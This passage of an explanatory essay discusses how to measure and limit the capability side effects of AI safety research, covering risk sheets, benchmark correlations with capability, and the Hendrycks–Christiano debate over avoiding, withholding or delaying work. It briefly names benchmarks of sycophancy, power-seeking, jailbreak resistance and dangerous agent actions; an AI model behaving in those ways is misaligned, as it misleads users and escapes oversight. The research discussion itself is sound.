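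Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for several existing papers, including one of their own, which introduced 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To finish the experiments sooner, the team had modified a popular software library so that GPT-2 produced text faster. They admitted on the sheet that this contributed to capabilities research, but left the box blank because other tools already gave similar speedups. They were probably right, but the example shows that the people who did the work also decide which side effects are too small to count.

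Another sheet covers adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on pictures altered to mislead them. Other researchers had found that adversarial training could improve language models, but Hendrycks and Mazeika again left the box blank, partly because the paper they were assessing did not include those improvements. Applying the same reasoning to RLHF would leave out most of the side effect, which came from what OpenAI did with the method after the early papers.

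Under the sheet, strongly reducing capabilities or economic value also counts against a method, since companies are then unlikely to use it unless regulation forces them to. An ideal method would therefore have neither a large alignment tax nor a noticeable capability externality, so the range of acceptable effects on capabilities is narrow. Adversarial training had too large an alignment tax. It made classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures and much more expensive to train, and most companies did not use it. RLHF falls outside the range because it has a noticeable capability externality.

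### Testing safety and capability together

Hendrycks and Mazeika also asked researchers to measure how much a method improves both a safety goal and a measure of general capabilities, such as accuracy at recognising pictures. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Models that recognise ordinary pictures more accurately also tend to notice strange ones more often, so a researcher could report progress on anomaly detection just by building a better classifier. A method improves the balance between safety and capabilities only if it does better than this trend. More cautious researchers can aim for methods that leave general capabilities about the same.

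This test depends on choosing the right safety goal. Truthfulness is too broad because it includes a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika divided it into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (having the right amount of confidence in them) and honesty (reporting them as they are). Suppose a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it says "Sydney", it is honest but inaccurate. If it says it is 60% sure, and it is right about 60% of the time when it says this, it is well calibrated. Teaching it that the capital is Canberra improves its accuracy, which is a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

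RLHF raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA but made its calibration worse. Someone who measured only "truthfulness" would have reported a clear gain in safety, even though calibration is one of the two parts of truthfulness that Hendrycks and Mazeika considered safety goals.

### One capability score for many models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capabilities. The team, which included Hendrycks and Mazeika, used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capabilities as progress on safety.

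The team took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. They rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. The large Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

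They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark. This compares rankings. With n models, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × S / (n × (n² − 1))

where S is found by taking the difference between each model's two ranks, squaring it, and adding up the squares. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2 and 4 on safety. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so S is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%.

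The table shows some of the results. A higher score on every benchmark means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
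| MT-Bench | Conversation, judged by AI to match human preferences | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Public votes between two models' answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
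| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general capabilities. They also found that models that know more about morality can behave worse, as the results for ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI show.

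The two conversation benchmarks are the most relevant to RLHF, because they measure whether people like a model's answers. Ren and colleagues argued that a company can improve its results on them just by building a larger model. Some of the best base models did better on MT-Bench than many chat models. This supports Christiano's view that better base models accounted for much of chatbots' appeal, though it doesn't show how much RLHF added to any particular model.

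### Later studies of safety benchmarks

Later research suggests that these correlations depend heavily on the choice of benchmark and models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to take dangerous actions when working as agents, found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and Elo ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both had high ratings, but Gemini was among the most likely to behave dangerously and Claude was much less likely to. *PropensityBench* uses these ratings, which come from public votes, to measure capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had treated them as a benchmark of alignment. This difference illustrates how hard it is to separate capability from alignment when people prefer more capable models.

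*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four benchmarks of agents' safety on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the agent behaved unsafely. The correlation between R-Judge scores and scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, was 71% when the researchers counted success on both safe and unsafe records, but only 16% when they counted success on safe records alone. The second figure had been 85% when they had tested only nine models. On R-Judge's own headline measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

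The researchers also thought at first they had found a trade-off between two of the benchmarks. The correlation was −64% with seven models, but 2% with 18. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, about a quarter of the samples showed a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is better but still small. If capability and safety were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation above about 39% or below about −39% one time in 20. The results for ETHICS and WMDP are far outside that range, but those for Discrim-Eval and Human Jailbreaks are within it. Models from the same company also tend to resemble one another, so these 26 provide less evidence than 26 independent models would.

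Safety may not be a single quantity that can be compared with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) studied 56 benchmarks and found that those supposed to measure the same capability usually ranked models similarly, while those supposed to measure the same kind of safety did not. The safety benchmarks may still be good, since one label may cover several properties. But their disagreement makes the "safety-capabilities ratio" that Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to improve hard to calculate, because the result depends on which safety benchmark is used.

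### Why a correlation does not measure one project

A correlation across models reveals little about what any research project contributed. If a new alignment method made every model more capable by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same, and so would the correlation, even though the method had a large capability externality. The correlation would also stay the same if a method made every model safer by the same amount without changing its capability. Measuring the side effect requires comparing the same model with and without the method.

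Ren and colleagues' results on calibration show how much the choice of metric can matter. Many researchers measure calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. It combines calibration error with a term that depends on accuracy. With yes-or-no outcomes, a model that is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the less accurate model does worse even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, the correlation between accuracy and performance on the Brier score was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. Ren and colleagues accepted, however, that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on one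 model, where accuracy can stay fixed.

A correlation can also reflect how models happened to be developed rather than the nature of the safety problem. One reader of the study suggested that newer models may be both more capable and safer because their developers had access to newer safety methods. If developers begin removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the strongly negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. A researcher could also choose models that make a benchmark look more or less independent of capability.

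A member of the team agreed that the correlations do not show cause and might not hold for more capable models or new safety methods. He saw them as a starting point for asking which safety problems will remain as models grow. This question helps researchers decide what to work on, since they can leave a problem alone if larger models will solve it anyway. But a high correlation does not always mean that targeted work is pointless. In a discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a co-author pointed out that the size of the differences matters too. If the best model scores 53 on a safety test and the worst scores 50, their ranking may match capability perfectly even though making models more capable barely raises the score.

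None of these measurements captures commercial value. The comparison of GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF holds the base model fixed, as it should, and shows almost no externality in the narrow sense. But it doesn't measure how many more people wanted to use the model after RLHF, how much investment followed, or how soon another company would have released something similar. To estimate those effects, researchers would need sales figures and a believable account of what would have happened without the research, and they have neither when they start a project.

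Hendrycks defended the narrow measure in the LessWrong discussion where he blamed the InstructGPT work for hastening ChatGPT. He accepted that safer systems are more likely to be deployed, but thought the effect of this was very small compared with that of directly improving general capabilities. He also argued that worrying about every possible cause of faster progress would rule out too much, since even warning people about AI draws attention and money to it. He preferred to focus on general capabilities because they can be measured and matter most.

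This is a sensible reason for using the measure, but his main example doesn't fit it well. The competition and investment he attributed to InstructGPT came largely from making a model people wanted to use. Helpfulness is on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of general goals, so the work would have been flagged on the risk sheet, but a capability score based on exams might not have reflected it at all.

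### Should researchers avoid every side effect?

Hendrycks and Christiano disagreed about what researchers should do with such measurements. Hendrycks accepted that the underlying aim was to improve safety relative to capabilities, but he thought researchers should aim for as few general capability externalities as possible rather than decide case by case whether an advance in capabilities was worth it. His reasons were that the effects are uncertain, companies have strong incentives to build superhuman models, and people easily persuade themselves that what they want to do is justified. He also thought a clear rule would matter more as the field grew, because thousands of researchers cannot all be trusted to make such a delicate judgement. He acknowledged that he might just be unusually risk-averse.

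Christiano thought the rule gave up too much. He proposed judging a project by

V = S − X × A

where S is the progress it makes on safety, A is how much it accelerates AI, and X is how much harm each unit of acceleration does. His example compares a project that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities with one that produces 1 unit of safety and none of capabilities. The first is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better whenever X is below 9. A plain ratio would always favour the second project, because dividing by zero makes it look infinitely good however little it achieves.

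Christiano did not give a value for X, but he measured both kinds of progress by the labour needed to make it, so X can be roughly estimated. Suppose 100 researchers each produce one unit a week, 10 of them working on safety and 90 on capabilities. One accidental unit of capabilities brings powerful AI about a ninetieth of a week closer. The safety researchers would have produced 10/90, or about 0.11, units in that time. If lost safety research were the only harm from acceleration, X would therefore be about 0.11. For X to reach 9, losing a week before powerful AI arrives would have to be about 80 times as bad as losing that week's safety research alone.

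Time also has other uses, such as passing laws, so X should be higher than 0.11. But it is hard to see why it would be 80 times higher. This supports Christiano's complaint that he had not seen a reasonable calculation justifying so much emphasis on capability externalities. It also fits his estimate that safety research as a whole speeds up AI by less than 1%.

However, the calculation helps only if researchers can estimate S and A fairly well. Suppose X is 4 and a researcher expects 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, which makes the project worth 6. If both estimates are too optimistic by a factor of two, the true figures are 5 and 2, and the project is harmful, with a value of −3. Larger mistakes happen, as when Christiano misjudged by a factor of about 100 how large models had to be before debate and amplification became interesting.

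Bias can also work in the other direction. Another LessWrong post argued that people who worry about AI tend to exaggerate the harm they might do. They fear making things worse more than they value making things better, so they take seriously the vague possibility that a paper will speed up AI but dismiss equally vague benefits. A reply pointed out that some projects do speed up AI a lot while adding very little safety, and that nobody can identify them without considering the effect. The risk of self-deception is therefore a good reason to have someone else check an estimate, but a weaker reason for a fixed rule, because a rule that forbids Christiano's first example would lose 8 units of value if X were 1.

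Whether a project is called safety research does not change how much closer it brings powerful AI, so the label cannot settle the argument either. Ren and colleagues wanted to define AI safety as research whose goals are measurably separate from general advances in capabilities. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. RLHF research with that aim would count as safety research under this second definition, but much of it might not under the first.

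### Choosing different topics

The most direct way to follow Hendrycks's rule is to choose subjects that seem to have little effect on general capabilities. He recommended most work on adversarial robustness, along with transparency, anomaly detection, honesty and trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model). He and Mazeika also suggested that researchers who want to teach AI human values should use lasting ones, such as friendship and knowledge, rather than users' opinions about which summary or piece of code is better. Their own research on moral behaviour in text games takes this approach.

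Christiano replied that many of these subjects have commercial value. Unreliability is one of the main reasons companies cannot use AI for more tasks, so research that makes real systems more robust also makes them easier to sell. He thought this was even clearer for honesty, because companies such as Google were reluctant to release chatbots that confidently said false things. Hendrycks answered that he was not counting everything that made a product more valuable. So the two were partly talking about different effects, and Hendrycks's list is much safer by his own definition than by Christiano's.

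Researchers who avoid commercially useful subjects also avoid many of the problems developers have. Christiano thought that solving such problems was a large part of how machine learning makes progress, and that researchers who refused to work on them would give up realistic approaches to safety for only a small delay in AI progress. Avoiding these subjects conflicts especially with competitive alignment. A method that is useless to companies won't help them sell AI, but they probably won't adopt it without regulation.

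A milder version of avoidance is for safety researchers to leave a subject once industry is willing to pay for it. Hendrycks said that if adversarial robustness became the best way to make image classifiers more accurate, many capabilities researchers would start working on it and safety researchers should move on. Nielsen's argument against market-supplied safety supports a similar conclusion. This loses less research than avoiding the subject from the start, because the early work still gets done. But the people who take over may solve only the part of the problem that customers notice. They may, for instance, stop a model from sounding dishonest without checking whether it is dishonest. Examples of researchers leaving for this reason are hard to find.

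Christiano was more sympathetic to a rule about timing. He thought safety researchers should not build larger models sooner just to study their safety problems. They could do research that works at the current scale, prepare experiments for later, and wait for others to build the larger models. Deliberately scaling up has a larger side effect than ordinary safety research, and much of the work it allows would be just as easy a little later. He considered the question complicated, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for scaling did not persuade him. Hendrycks and Mazeika also wanted safety researchers to leave capability improvements to the rest of the field.

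The two men came closest to agreeing on this rule, and GPT-3 is the clearest case of safety-minded people doing the opposite. The rule's drawback is that safety research may start late, when companies are already using the new models, and some problems may be impossible to study until then.

### Withholding results

Researchers can also do the work and keep the results private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has long kept some of its ideas secret. Some alignment researchers think it is too cautious, but outsiders can't judge whether that is true because they don't know the ideas.

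The participant who replied to the LessWrong post about exaggerated fears sometimes withholds his own work. He sees no hurry to publish an idea if it is right and people will have to discover it on the way to building AGI, since someone else will eventually publish it and he can then discuss it openly. He publishes other work when he thinks the benefits are greater. He said he found these choices stressful and would never know whether they were right, but he preferred deciding case by case to a blanket policy.

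The main drawback of secrecy is that it slows alignment research, since researchers learn from one another's results and can find mistakes in them. Researchers who publish little may also have less influence in the field. In competitive alignment, secrecy also keeps a low-overhead safety method from the other companies that are supposed to use it.

Withholding papers would have prevented some side effects better than others. H3's designers learned about induction heads from published interpretability research, so secrecy might have delayed their use of the idea. It would have done much less to keep RLHF out of ChatGPT, because OpenAI's alignment and product teams worked in the same company. Secrecy might have slowed OpenAI's rivals, although DeepMind had taken part in the first experiments and several OpenAI researchers later founded Anthropic.

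### Delaying release

Christiano wanted critics to focus on how companies release their models. He thought they should object when a company creates excitement to gain an advantage, not when safety research makes a product more workable. He was not certain that OpenAI meant to create excitement with ChatGPT, but he thought it likely enough to show that the company was not very worried about doing so.

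He cited Anthropic as an example of good behaviour because it had kept its assistant for research, giving up useful publicity. Delaying a release also keeps a useful product from customers and, if Christiano's argument about overhangs is right, leaves the public less prepared for what comes next.

Anthropic's decision did not prevent the surge of investment, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. A single company can delay the reaction only as long as its rivals also wait. OpenAI showed restraint when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but it did so because of the model's faults, not to avoid attention.

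The research is also hard to separate from the release. Alignment researchers at a company rarely decide when it launches a product, but they can often guess what it will do with their work. If they expect their employer to release a chatbot with great publicity as soon as it is reliable enough, the publicity is a foreseeable result of making it reliable. Christiano's formula counts acceleration however it comes about, so a researcher who uses it should include the likely release in A, even if someone else decides on the release.
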